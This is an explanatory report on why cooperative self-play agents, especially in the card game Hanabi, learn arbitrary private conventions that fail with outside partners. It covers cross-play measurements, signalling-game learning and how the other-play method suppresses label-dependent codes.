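# Private conventions learned in cooperative self-play, and the training methods that suppress them

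## What is a private convention, and why is Hanabi used to study it?

A private convention is an arbitrary rule for what an action means or how to choose between equally good options. Only copies of one trained agent, or agents that trained together, share it. Such conventions arise in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to raise a shared score. An agent that trains only with copies of itself can score very well by using these conventions, but it may do badly with an outside partner that does not know them. Researchers often study the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players cannot see their own cards.

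In this report, a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. A copy is another running instance of the same policy, with the same weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). A training run, or seed, trains one policy from its own random starting point, so two runs of the same method produce different policies.

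### Conventions in a very small game

The usual definition of a convention goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows Lewis and treats a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one workable answer. It sustains itself because, once everybody follows it, nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it.

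In a toy game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small guaranteed reward. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reuse the game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* and point out that "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both earn the full 10 points. The rules favour neither convention, but if Alice follows one and Bob the other, Bob guesses wrong every time.

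### One turn of Hanabi

Hanabi is a game for two to five players, and most of the research uses the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point for each card on a stack, for a maximum of 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so the partner can see them but the holder cannot.

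The players share eight hint tokens and three life tokens. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or gives a hint. A hint uses one hint token and names a colour or a rank, and the player must point out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores one hint token. The players lose a life token when someone plays a card that does not fit, and the game ends when they lose the third.

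Suppose the green stack has only its 1. Alice sees that Bob's second card is a green 2, which can be played next, and that he has no other green card. She spends a token, points to the card and says "green". Bob now knows that this card is green and that his other four are not. He would know this even if Alice had chosen her hint at random. Information that an action reveals through the rules of the game alone, whatever the partner intended, is called grounded information.

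Suppose Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is green, and the only green card on the table is a 1. If Bob sees no other green cards in Alice's hand or among the discards, his card is equally likely to be any of the remaining nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 2 can be played, so his chance of success is two in nine, about 22%, and on grounded information alone he should not play the card. But if he and Alice share a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play it", and Bob can play at once. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of green card to explain the difference between grounded information and a convention.

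The calculation works for any position because the rules fix which cards remain possible. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) applies it to 9,017 plays from 425 online games between people. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content of the hints. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce this gap, so it does not prove that the players had a prior agreement.

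Hanabi players can infer some of what a hint implies without any prior agreement. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, observe that complete beginners hint at playable cards in their first game, and that their partners play those cards while knowing only part of what they are. The partners infer that a card is playable by asking why anyone would give that hint. A private convention, unlike this inference, is arbitrary, so a newcomer cannot work it out by thinking about what a sensible partner would want.

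### Why researchers chose Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* established the game as a benchmark for artificial intelligence, partly because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, whereas naming the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50. A single hint can cover several cards, but they conclude that the literal information in hints still cannot fully identify every card the team needs to play. Strong teams therefore have to get more out of a hint than its literal meaning.

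Hanabi also has no separate channel for talk, so players can signal only through moves that use up tokens, cards or turns. Many earlier experiments on communication between agents let them send messages without using up any resources. Every Hanabi player sees every move, so discards and plays can carry messages, just as hints can. By default, players don't have to remember earlier hints, because the open-source software that Bard and colleagues released tracks what those hints have revealed about each card.

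"The Hanabi Challenge: A New Frontier for AI Research" sets two challenges. In the first, one learning process controls all the players and tries to raise their joint score. In the second, an agent must play with unfamiliar teammates. The learning agents of 2019 failed almost completely at the second challenge, including those that played well with the teammates they had trained with.

Hanabi scores from different papers may not be comparable, especially for the pairings that reveal private conventions, because papers differ on what a team scores when it loses all three lives. Under the published rules, it scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow this rule, as do Hu and colleagues in *Off-Belief Learning* and Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Much of the research before 2019 instead let the team keep its points, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues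 (2020) did the same in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* when they tested their agents with people. A team that has placed 15 cards when it makes its third mistake scores 0 under the published rules and 15 under the alternative. Bard and colleagues expect the choice to matter little in games between copies of the same agent, which seldom misread each other, but found that it matters a good deal between strangers.

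### Conventions that people teach and conventions that training leaves behind

Serious Hanabi players also use conventions, and they write them down. The H-Group, an online community formed in 2016, maintains a public set that its members agree on before a game starts. Its *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour to read, distinguishes "play clues", which promise that a card can be played, from "save clues", which keep a card from being discarded. Every clue has exactly one card as its focus. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the system as a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt to their strength, not a single strategy. Still, as Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, it lets people who have never practised together play together, and researchers now also use it to test agents.

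Bard and colleagues caution that "convention" is only a convenient abstraction for a trained agent, which learns a policy and no explicit list of rules. Researchers have to infer the rules from behaviour, for instance by counting which move tends to follow which hint across a thousand games. Hu and colleagues (2020) used such counts to compare two agents trained by the same method in separate runs. One agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while the other took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Colour has no natural connection with a card's position, so neither reading is more correct.

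Human conventions can be just as arbitrary, such as which side of the road a country drives on, but a stranger can look that rule up. A private convention exists only in the weights of the agents that learned it, and another agent usually has to train with them to learn it.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself as partners. Cross-play, the standard test for private conventions, pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. If the agents have learned different conventions, they will misread each other even though each plays well with copies of itself.

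The formulas for two players are short. A policy $\pi$ has a part for each seat at the table, $\pi^1$ for the first player and $\pi^2$ for the second. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the average score when those two parts play together. The self-play score of a policy is then

$$\mathrm{SP}(\pi) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

For policies $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ from two training runs, the cross-play score averages over who sits where:

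$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_a, \pi_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\, J(\pi_a^1, \pi_b^2) + J(\pi_b^1, \pi_a^2) \,\right].$$

To judge a training method, researchers run it several times. They average the self-play score (SP) over the runs and the cross-play score (XP) over all pairs of different runs, then subtract the XP average from the SP average. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) interpret a large difference as a sign that agents depend on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

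In the cat-and-dog game, run *a* might learn that "light on" means cat, while run *b* learns that it means dog. Each policy scores 10 in self-play, but the two score −10 together, whichever one plays Alice, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 20 points. If both runs had instead learned that Alice removes the barrier and Bob names the animal he sees, every pairing would score 5 and there would be no gap. The aim is a high cross-play score rather than just a small gap, since two agents that always bail out immediately also have no gap but score only 1.

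In 2020, Hu and colleagues named this aim zero-shot coordination, the task of designing a training method whose separately trained agents cooperate when they first meet. They imagine several firms building self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The firms may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what their cars will do in a particular situation, and the cars do not practice together. Ideally, to test a method, separate teams would each program it from scratch and then pair the resulting agents. That is expensive, and Wolski and colleagues note that researchers nearly always train a single implementation from several random starting points instead.

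Cross-play does not test agents with partners from outside the method, such as a person, a hand-written bot or an agent trained another way. Cooperation with such partners is called ad-hoc teamplay. Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unseen partners. If a method's agents cannot work with one another, there is little reason to expect them to work with anyone else.

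### Signalling conventions and choice conventions

The light bulb and the green card are examples of signalling conventions, which give a meaning to an action that the partner sees. A signalling convention needs a channel through which Bob can observe the light or the hint before he acts on it. Without that channel, the convention doesn't work, however well both players know it.

A choice convention picks one of several equally good options, and the partner doesn't need to see anything for it to work. Hu and colleagues use ten identical levers to illustrate the problem. Two players each pull one without knowing the other's choice, and they earn a point only if they pull the same one. Strangers who choose at random succeed one time in ten. Self-play solves the problem during training, because any lever will do as long as both players settle on it. Two copies of a policy that always pulls the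 seventh lever earn the point every time without communicating. An agent from another training run may have settled on the third lever, in which case it would never earn the point with either of them.

Hanabi contains both choice conventions and signalling conventions, and they can depend on each other. FireFlower, a hand-written bot that Bard and colleagues describe, discards its oldest unprotected card whenever it holds no provably useless card. The bot cannot see its own hand, so several cards may seem equally disposable, and the rule determines which one it discards. This rule is a choice convention, and a partner who knows it can tell which card the bot will discard next without any signal. A signalling convention builds on it, in which a hint about that oldest card usually means "keep this one".

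## Why does self-play produce signals that only copies understand?

Self-play rewards a pair of agents for understanding each other, whichever code they use. When many codes work equally well, chance events early in training lead the pair to favour one of them, and further training strengthens that preference. Chance events differ between runs, so an agent from another run may follow a different code.

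### How an arbitrary signal gets a meaning

Signalling games show the process in its simplest form. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the learning as draws from urns. The cat-and-dog game fits this description if Alice can use only the light bulb and wrong guesses carry no penalty.

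Alice has one urn for "cat" and one for "dog", each holding an "on" ball and an "off" ball. Bob has one urn for "on" and one for "off", each holding a "cat" ball and a "dog" ball. On each turn, Alice draws from the urn for the animal she sees and sets the light to match the ball. Bob draws from the urn for the light he sees and guesses the animal on his ball. They put the balls back, and if the guess was right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

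At first, every draw is a coin toss. Suppose Alice sees a cat and happens to draw "on", and Bob happens to draw "cat". Alice's cat urn now holds two "on" balls and one "off", while Bob's "on" urn holds two "cat" balls and one "dog". The next time a cat appears, their chance of success is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18},$$

or about 61%, up from 50%. The other half of the code also begins to form, although the pair has not yet succeeded with a dog. Bob is now less likely to answer "on" with "dog". When a dog appears, the pair therefore succeeds through "off" a quarter of the time and through "on" only a sixth of the time. More of the new balls will link "off" with "dog", and each one makes that link more likely to succeed again.

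If Alice had drawn "off" on the first turn, the same steps would have pushed the pair towards the opposite code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a 2009 proof that this kind of learning eventually produces a perfect code when there are two states, two signals and two acts. Both codes are equally likely because the urns start out even, so two pairs that learn separately will end up with opposite codes half the time.

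Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected reward rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to the maximum. Learning can end in any of many codes, including some in which two signals mean the same thing or one signal covers two states. One of their examples reaches only 80% of the maximum reward. Separate pairs can therefore learn codes of different quality, as well as equally good codes with different labels.

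Hanabi leaves much more room for arbitrary choices. Two-player Hanabi has five colours and five card positions, so there are 120 ways to make each colour stand for a different position. Swapping colours turns any of these codes into any other without changing the rules, so all 120 work equally well.

### Why training does not prefer one code

Self-play looks for the policy with the highest score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the parts for the two seats. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red and green throughout. As Hu and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper on other-play, relabelling both parts has no effect on the score:

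$$J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Relabelling only one player's part can ruin coordination, because that player then uses the red-for-green code and the other does not. Self-play never tests that mixed pairing, so the failure does not affect training. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) write in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if several incompatible policies share the top score, self-play "will in general randomly learn any one of these policies".

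The same indifference does no harm in two-player games such as chess and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bard and colleagues explain that the equilibria of those games are interchangeable, so a player can follow its part of one equilibrium against an opponent following another and lose nothing. In a cooperative game, both players have to follow the same equilibrium.

Hanabi agents usually learn both to give hints and to respond to them with a single network. Bard and colleagues call this a standard way to speed up learning, and the agents they trained used the same weights in every seat. Suppose a game goes well after one copy names green and the other plays its newest card. Training can then make the network more likely to give that hint in similar positions and to respond to it in that way. Both copies use the updated weights in the next game. A code can also develop without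 a shared network. Alice and Bob develop one with separate urns because the same successes reinforce both of them.

Once agents share a code, small experiments rarely change it. If Alice tries "off" for a cat while Bob still takes it to mean "dog", the attempt fails, even though the opposite code would work just as well if both switched. Bard and colleagues make the same point about Hanabi, where the value of a hint depends on every other situation in which the player would give it. An agent that tries one unusual move at a time can therefore misjudge how well a different code would work.

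Learning can also stall before a useful code forms. An agent gains nothing by making its hints informative if its partner ignores them, and the partner has no reason to attend to hints that carry no information. Bard and colleagues trained their Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA), a learner that adjusts its policy directly, in 50 separate two-player runs. About a third of the runs stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving.

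### Nine good levers and one slightly worse one

The lever game isolates the problem because the players have nothing to signal. In one variant, nine of the ten levers give a reward of 1.0 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives only 0.9.

A lever's value to either player is its payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner pulls it too. If both players start by choosing at random, each of the nine better levers is worth 0.10 and the tenth is worth 0.09. Suppose the random starting point instead gives the seventh lever a 12% chance. Pulling it is then worth 0.12, so training raises its probability, which raises its value to the partner. Eventually both players pull the seventh lever every time and earn 1.0.

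Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game from 30 random starting points. Self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine better levers, two runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The game was small enough that they could calculate the training updates exactly, so noisy learning does not explain the failure.

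Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one of its kind, so any partner that reasoned the same way would choose it too. Self-play methods that seek the highest team score skip it, since with a known partner it scores 0.1 less than the others. Treutlein and colleagues describe a similar choice for two robots on a collision course, which can both swerve left, both swerve right, or slow down. Self-play settles on a side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

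### A method that makes exploratory moves readable

The best-known Hanabi measurements come from agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which Hu and Foerster (2019) introduced in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SAD addresses a conflict between exploring and being understood. During training, an agent usually makes the move it rates highest (the greedy move), but sometimes makes a random one to see whether it works better. Its partner sees the move but doesn't know whether it was greedy or random.

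If the agent explores with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $|U|$ possible moves, the probability of seeing move $u$ in situation $h$ is

$$P(u \mid h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u = u^*(h)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|},$$

where $u^*(h)$ is the greedy move and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last term is the same in every situation, so it blurs whatever the partner could infer from the move.

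Random exploration moves do the most to make rare, precise messages less informative. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible moves, and the highest exploration rate in Hu and Foerster's Hanabi training was 10%. Suppose Alice's greedy policy gives a particular hint in only one situation, which Bob thinks is 1% likely. At that exploration rate, she gives the hint with probability 0.905 in that situation and 0.005 in any other. Seeing the hint raises Bob's confidence to only about 65%, although without exploration he would be certain.

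During training, SAD gives the partner the greedy move as an extra input, even when the agent made a random move instead. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the move the partner sees is the greedy one and can fill that input without a hidden channel. In a small test game, some strategies earn 8 points without communication, while full communication earns 10. Adding the greedy move as an input raised the average from about 9.5 to 9.97 over 100 runs. The benefit was much smaller in two-player Hanabi, where 13 SAD runs averaged 23.87 in self-play, compared with 23.83 for a similar learner without the extra input.

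SAD makes an intricate code easier to learn, but it still rewards all relabelled versions of that code equally.

### What happened when SAD agents met

In 2020 Hu and colleagues retrained SAD with four network shapes. Each had one or two ordinary layers followed by two memory layers, with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Three runs of each shape produced 12 models, and every pair of models played 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. Removing the worst model raised the average between different models only to 3.02, so a single bad run doesn't explain the low score.

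The mismatched colour hint in the previous section came from this experiment. The SAD agent with the best cross-play score hinted the fifth colour in the game's list to mean "discard your first card", but its worst partner took this hint to mean "play your second card".

Suppose the first agent names the fifth colour to get the second agent to discard a useless first card. The second agent plays its second card instead. If that card doesn't fit, the team loses a life and the second agent keeps the useless card. When the second agent gives the same hint to get a playable card played, the first agent discards a different card, which the team may need. Each agent has learned a response that makes sense when the hint comes from a copy of itself.

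These conventions may convey what to do with a card without identifying it. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained models to infer hidden cards from the play of several SAD agents, then tested them on an unseen agent. The models' predictions were generally better if that agent cooperated well with one of the training agents. This link was clearer when the models predicted only whether a card was playable or discardable than when they predicted its colour and rank. The researchers infer that SAD's conventions mainly concern how to use a card, which fits the example of the fifth colour.

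ACHA agents showed the same problem before SAD did. In 2019, Bard and colleagues paired their ten best two-player ACHA agents with one another. All scored at least 20 with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard its fourth card. Another used different colours to point to different playable cards.

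### Self-play does not always produce incompatible codes

Self-play does nothing to prevent private codes, but later measurements do not support the claim that it always produces them. How often separate runs disagree depends heavily on the training setup. The table compares the 2020 results with two later sets of measurements. Muglich and colleagues tested published SAD models that differed only in their random seeds. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tested independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method that directly adjusts the probability of each move. Its entropy setting controls how strongly training encourages an agent to spread its choices over several moves.

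| Self-play training in two-player Hanabi | Runs | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SAD, four network shapes | 12 | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| SAD, seeds only | 13 | 23.97 | 6.26 | Muglich and colleagues |
| SAD with a card-prediction task, four network shapes | 12 | 24.09 | 17.65 | Hu and colleagues |
| IPPO, entropy setting 0.01 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
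| IPPO, entropy setting 0.05 | 4 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |

The five self-play averages are within about half a point of each other, while the cross-play averages range from 2.52 to 24.45. A high self-play score is therefore almost no help in telling whether an agent's code is private.

The network in the third row had to choose moves and also predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and Foerster had added this card-prediction task to help agents decode their partners' greedy moves. Hu and colleagues think it improved cross-play by encouraging agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't distinguish it from others.

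In at least one run, the task did not prevent a private code. Excluding the worst of the 12 models raises the cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09, so that model must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. Paired with copies of itself, it played about as well as the others did with copies of themselves, so it had apparently learned a good code that none of them shared.

Network size also mattered, though the clearest evidence comes from SAD agents trained with other-play. Agents with the smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, while those with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower in cross-play. With plain SAD, agents from separate runs were incompatible even when their networks were small.

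Bard and colleagues also trained an agent called Rainbow, which remembered only the last action. Agents from separate training runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. After a hint about 1s, for example, two Rainbow agents from different runs played their newest card 50% and 54% of the time. The researchers suggested that short memory left fewer possible strategies, and that early failures may have given all the runs effectively the same starting point.

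Forkel and colleagues found the opposite with IPPO. Networks without memory needed a much higher entropy setting than networks with memory before separate runs became compatible. They suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation has to convey more with each move, and so relies on more specialised conventions. Rainbow and IPPO differ in too many other ways for us to determine the effect of memory by comparing them.

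Adding players can make a mismatch much worse. In games with more than two players, Forkel and colleagues measure cross-play by filling every seat from a different training run, so more conventions have to match at once. With the entropy setting at 0.01, IPPO's average cross-play score fell from 15.45 with two players to 3.57 with three, 0.31 with four and 0.32 with five, while its self-play score stayed above 24.

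In some tasks, agents from separate training runs seem to coordinate without much difficulty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play driving agents from five independent runs were about as successful and realistic with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. The tests used the versions of the agents with the best trade-offs between success and realism, which may have favoured ordinary driving over idiosyncratic habits.

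A good cross-play score can also hide private conventions that agents seldom use. Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four Hanabi agents, with each agent playing with different members of its own group. The agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own group and about 20 with partners from the other. The two groups had given colour hints very different meanings, but they scored well together mainly because they rarely used those hints. The researchers still judged the agents hard for people to play with.

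## How does other-play remove conventions that depend on arbitrary labels?

Other-play trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the same game under different labels. An agent might name green to mean "play your newest card", but its copy may see that hint as blue and respond differently. A code tied to one colour then fails in most training games, so training favours strategies that work whatever the partner calls the colours.

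### Symmetries and the other-play objective

The method starts from a game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues, who introduced other-play in 2020, define a symmetry as a one-to-one map $\phi$ that relabels states, actions and observations. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $a$ the players' actions, $s'$ the next state and $o$ what player $i$ observes. Then $\phi$ is a symmetry if, in every case,

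$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$

$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i).$$

The first line requires relabelled actions to lead to relabelled states with the same probabilities as before. The second requires the same rewards, and the third requires each player to see the relabelled version of what they would have seen. If a robot's goal is in the middle of a room, flipping the room left to right is a symmetry as long as the moves "left" and "right" swap too. In Hanabi, all 120 ways of rearranging the five colours are symmetries. Swapping the 1s with the 5s is not a symmetry, because the stacks run from 1 to 5 and the deck has three 1s of each colour but only one 5.

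A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\pi$ discards its first card after a red hint and $\phi$ swaps red and green, then $\phi(\pi)$ discards its first card after a green hint. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, whereas other-play relabels the partner's part at random and maximises the average:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\right].$$

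Here $\Phi$ is the set of all the symmetries, each equally likely.

Forkel and colleagues apply other-play to a version of the cat-and-dog game in which removing the barrier subtracts 3 points instead of 5. Under random relabelling, a player using a light-bulb code is as likely to have a partner with the matching code (10 points) as one with the opposite code (−10 points), so the code averages 0 points. Removing the barrier earns 7 points under every relabelling, so it is the best policy under other-play.

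### Why one random relabelling stands for two

The formula relabels only one player, but two separately trained agents may each have settled on their own labels. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes no difference:

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\, J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2))$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2)))$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\pi_\Phi).$$

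The second line applies an extra relabelling $\phi_1$ to both players, which leaves the score unchanged. In the third line, $\phi_1$ followed by a random $\phi_2$ is another random relabelling, just as a well-shuffled deck stays well shuffled when rearranged in some fixed way. The two players' relabellings are therefore independent. In the final term, $\pi_\Phi$ is a uniform mixture, in which each player separately picks one of the relabelled versions of $\pi$ at random before the game and follows it throughout.

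The mixture represents two designers who use the same method but have no shared labels, so each is equally likely to end up with any relabelled version of a policy. Other-play searches for the policy that scores best under those conditions.

From this result, Hu and colleagues claim that two designers who both use other-play have reached "the best possible meta-equilibrium". A pair of training methods is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching methods alone. They argue that, without labels, any training method must produce all the relabelled versions of a policy equally often, and that other-play finds the highest-scoring mixture of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues later found a gap in the argument.

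### The lever game under other-play

In the game with nine levers worth 1.0 and one worth 0.9, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine better levers. The policy "always pull the seventh lever" has an other-play value of 1/9, or about 0.11, because a randomly relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so always pulling it has an other-play value of 0.9.

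Hu and colleagues' other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. This result depends on both partners using other-play. An other-play agent paired with a self-play agent earns nothing in this game, because the self-play agent has settled on one of the other nine levers.

Training one agent to cope with many self-play partners would not solve the coordination problem. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the ten-lever game, such an agent would learn to choose at random among the nine better levers, because its partners pull those. Other-play changes both agents, so they can both choose an option that neither would have learned through self-play. But if all ten levers are identical, no option stands out and other-play does no better than chance.

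### Giving each player different colours

Large games have too many situations to compute the average exactly, so Hu and colleagues build the relabelling into the training games. At the start of each game, the software draws a separate random colour permutation for each player. Each player's network receives every card, stack and hint under that player's permutation, and the software translates the network's moves back into the real colours.

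Suppose Bob holds a red card, Alice's permutation shows red as green, and Bob's shows red as blue. Alice's network gives a green hint, the software turns it into a red hint, and Bob's network receives a blue hint. If the network has started to use green hints for "play your newest card" and blue hints for "discard your oldest", Bob discards his oldest card instead of playing his newest. The permutations change in the next game, so training cannot consistently reward a link between one colour and one response.

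The agents can still use a hint's literal content, because Bob's permutation applies to the stacks as well as the cards. If he learns that a card is "blue", he can compare it with the stack that he also sees as blue. The agents can also develop conventions that treat all colours alike.

The two permutations must be independent, because if both players saw the same rearranged colours, every colour code would work as well as before. Apart from this relabelling, the training is ordinary self-play, so designers can add other-play to any self-play algorithm.

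### How much cross-play improved in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, both with and without the card-prediction task. The table shows the results for these two versions and the two without other-play, again with 12 models each.

| Training in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
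| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play average by almost 13 points for plain SAD and more than 4 points for SAD with card prediction. The self-play averages fell by only 0.04 and 0.03 points, respectively. Evidently, Hanabi agents that don't give individual colours special meanings can score just as well with partners they know.

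Other-play alone helped less than card prediction alone, leaving a gap of 8.6 points between self-play and cross-play scores, compared with 6.4. But the card prediction task was designed for Hanabi, whereas other-play can work in any game whose symmetries the designer knows. Combining the two reduced the gap to about 2 points, so they seem to address partly different problems.

The new agents also used colour hints differently. Hu and colleagues report that the best agent trained with SAD and other-play tends to name a colour to tell its partner to keep a card, or to combine with a later rank hint to clear up an ambiguity. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but the researchers found the agent's hints easy to follow.

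### Twenty people play with two bots

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the method helped with human partners. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the other-play bot and one with the self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. The other-play bot, trained with both SAD additions, was the agent that had done best in cross-play. The researchers took the self-play bot from the earlier SAD project, also choosing it for its cross-play score.

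The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play bot (standard error 1.18), so the plausible ranges for the two averages are roughly 13 to 18 and 7 to 12. They lost all three lives in 9 of 20 games (45%) with the other-play bot and in 17 of 20 (85%) with the self-play bot.

Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot. The other-play bot's team scored higher on 15 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3. If neither bot had an advantage, the other-play bot's team would score higher on at least 15 of the 18 untied decks about 4 times in 1,000. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between these two bots.

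It is less certain how much of the difference came from other-play itself. The test used one bot for each method, and the two came from separate projects with different training set-ups. The participants all belonged to one club. They played each bot only once, so the test cannot show whether they would have learned to work with the self-play bot. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The self-play bot was also far from the worst of the self-play agents. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. That is close to the 22.07 average for agents trained like the other-play bot, although those also differed in network shape. With people, the two bots' scores were 6.6 points apart, so a fairly good cross-play score evidently did not make the self-play bot a good human partner.

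The averages also include points from games in which the team lost its third life. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero. Only three games with the self-play bot would have scored any points, so it could have averaged at most 3.75, even with perfect scores in all three. The other-play bot, with 11 scoring games, could have averaged at most 13.75.

Other-play scored 15.75 with people, while Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written bot from 2017 that averaged about 15. In a test with only 20 games per bot, that lead is too small to mean much. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the other-play result as the best documented score with people up to then, but also reports that people still regarded rule-based bots as better teammates.

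### Conventions that relabelling leaves in place

Other-play can only remove conventions that depend on labels it shuffles. One agent trained with SAD and other-play treated a hint of any colour as an instruction to play the fifth card. This rule is the same for every colour, so shuffling the colours leaves the policy unchanged, $\phi(\pi) = \pi$, and its other-play score equals its self-play score. Another run could equally learn to treat any colour hint as an instruction to discard the first card.

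This agent was the worst partner for the run's most compatible agent, and it was probably also the worst model in the group. Leaving out the worst model raises the group's cross-play average from 15.32 to 18.28, so that model averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. Rank codes can also survive, because the ranks are not interchangeable and other-play never shuffles them. An agent can still use "3" to mean "discard your second card".

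Two options can also be equally good without being symmetric. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) construct a game where two players earn a point immediately if both choose one option, and a point one step later if both choose the other. The delay makes the options distinguishable, so swapping them is not a symmetry of the game. Each option is still worth one point in total, and a run of other-play may settle on either.

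Designers also have to know the symmetries before training starts. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but Muglich and colleagues note that finding symmetries automatically can be computationally infeasible in large games. They learn approximate symmetries instead, and other researchers obtain symmetric policies without being given any symmetries.

The result of other-play depends on the set of relabellings it uses. If the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. Muglich and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, a set that can turn any policy into any other. An agent would then have to prepare for every possible partner, most of them very bad, and would learn the best response to someone who moves at random. A useful set has to produce the partners an agent might meet while leaving out incompetent ones.

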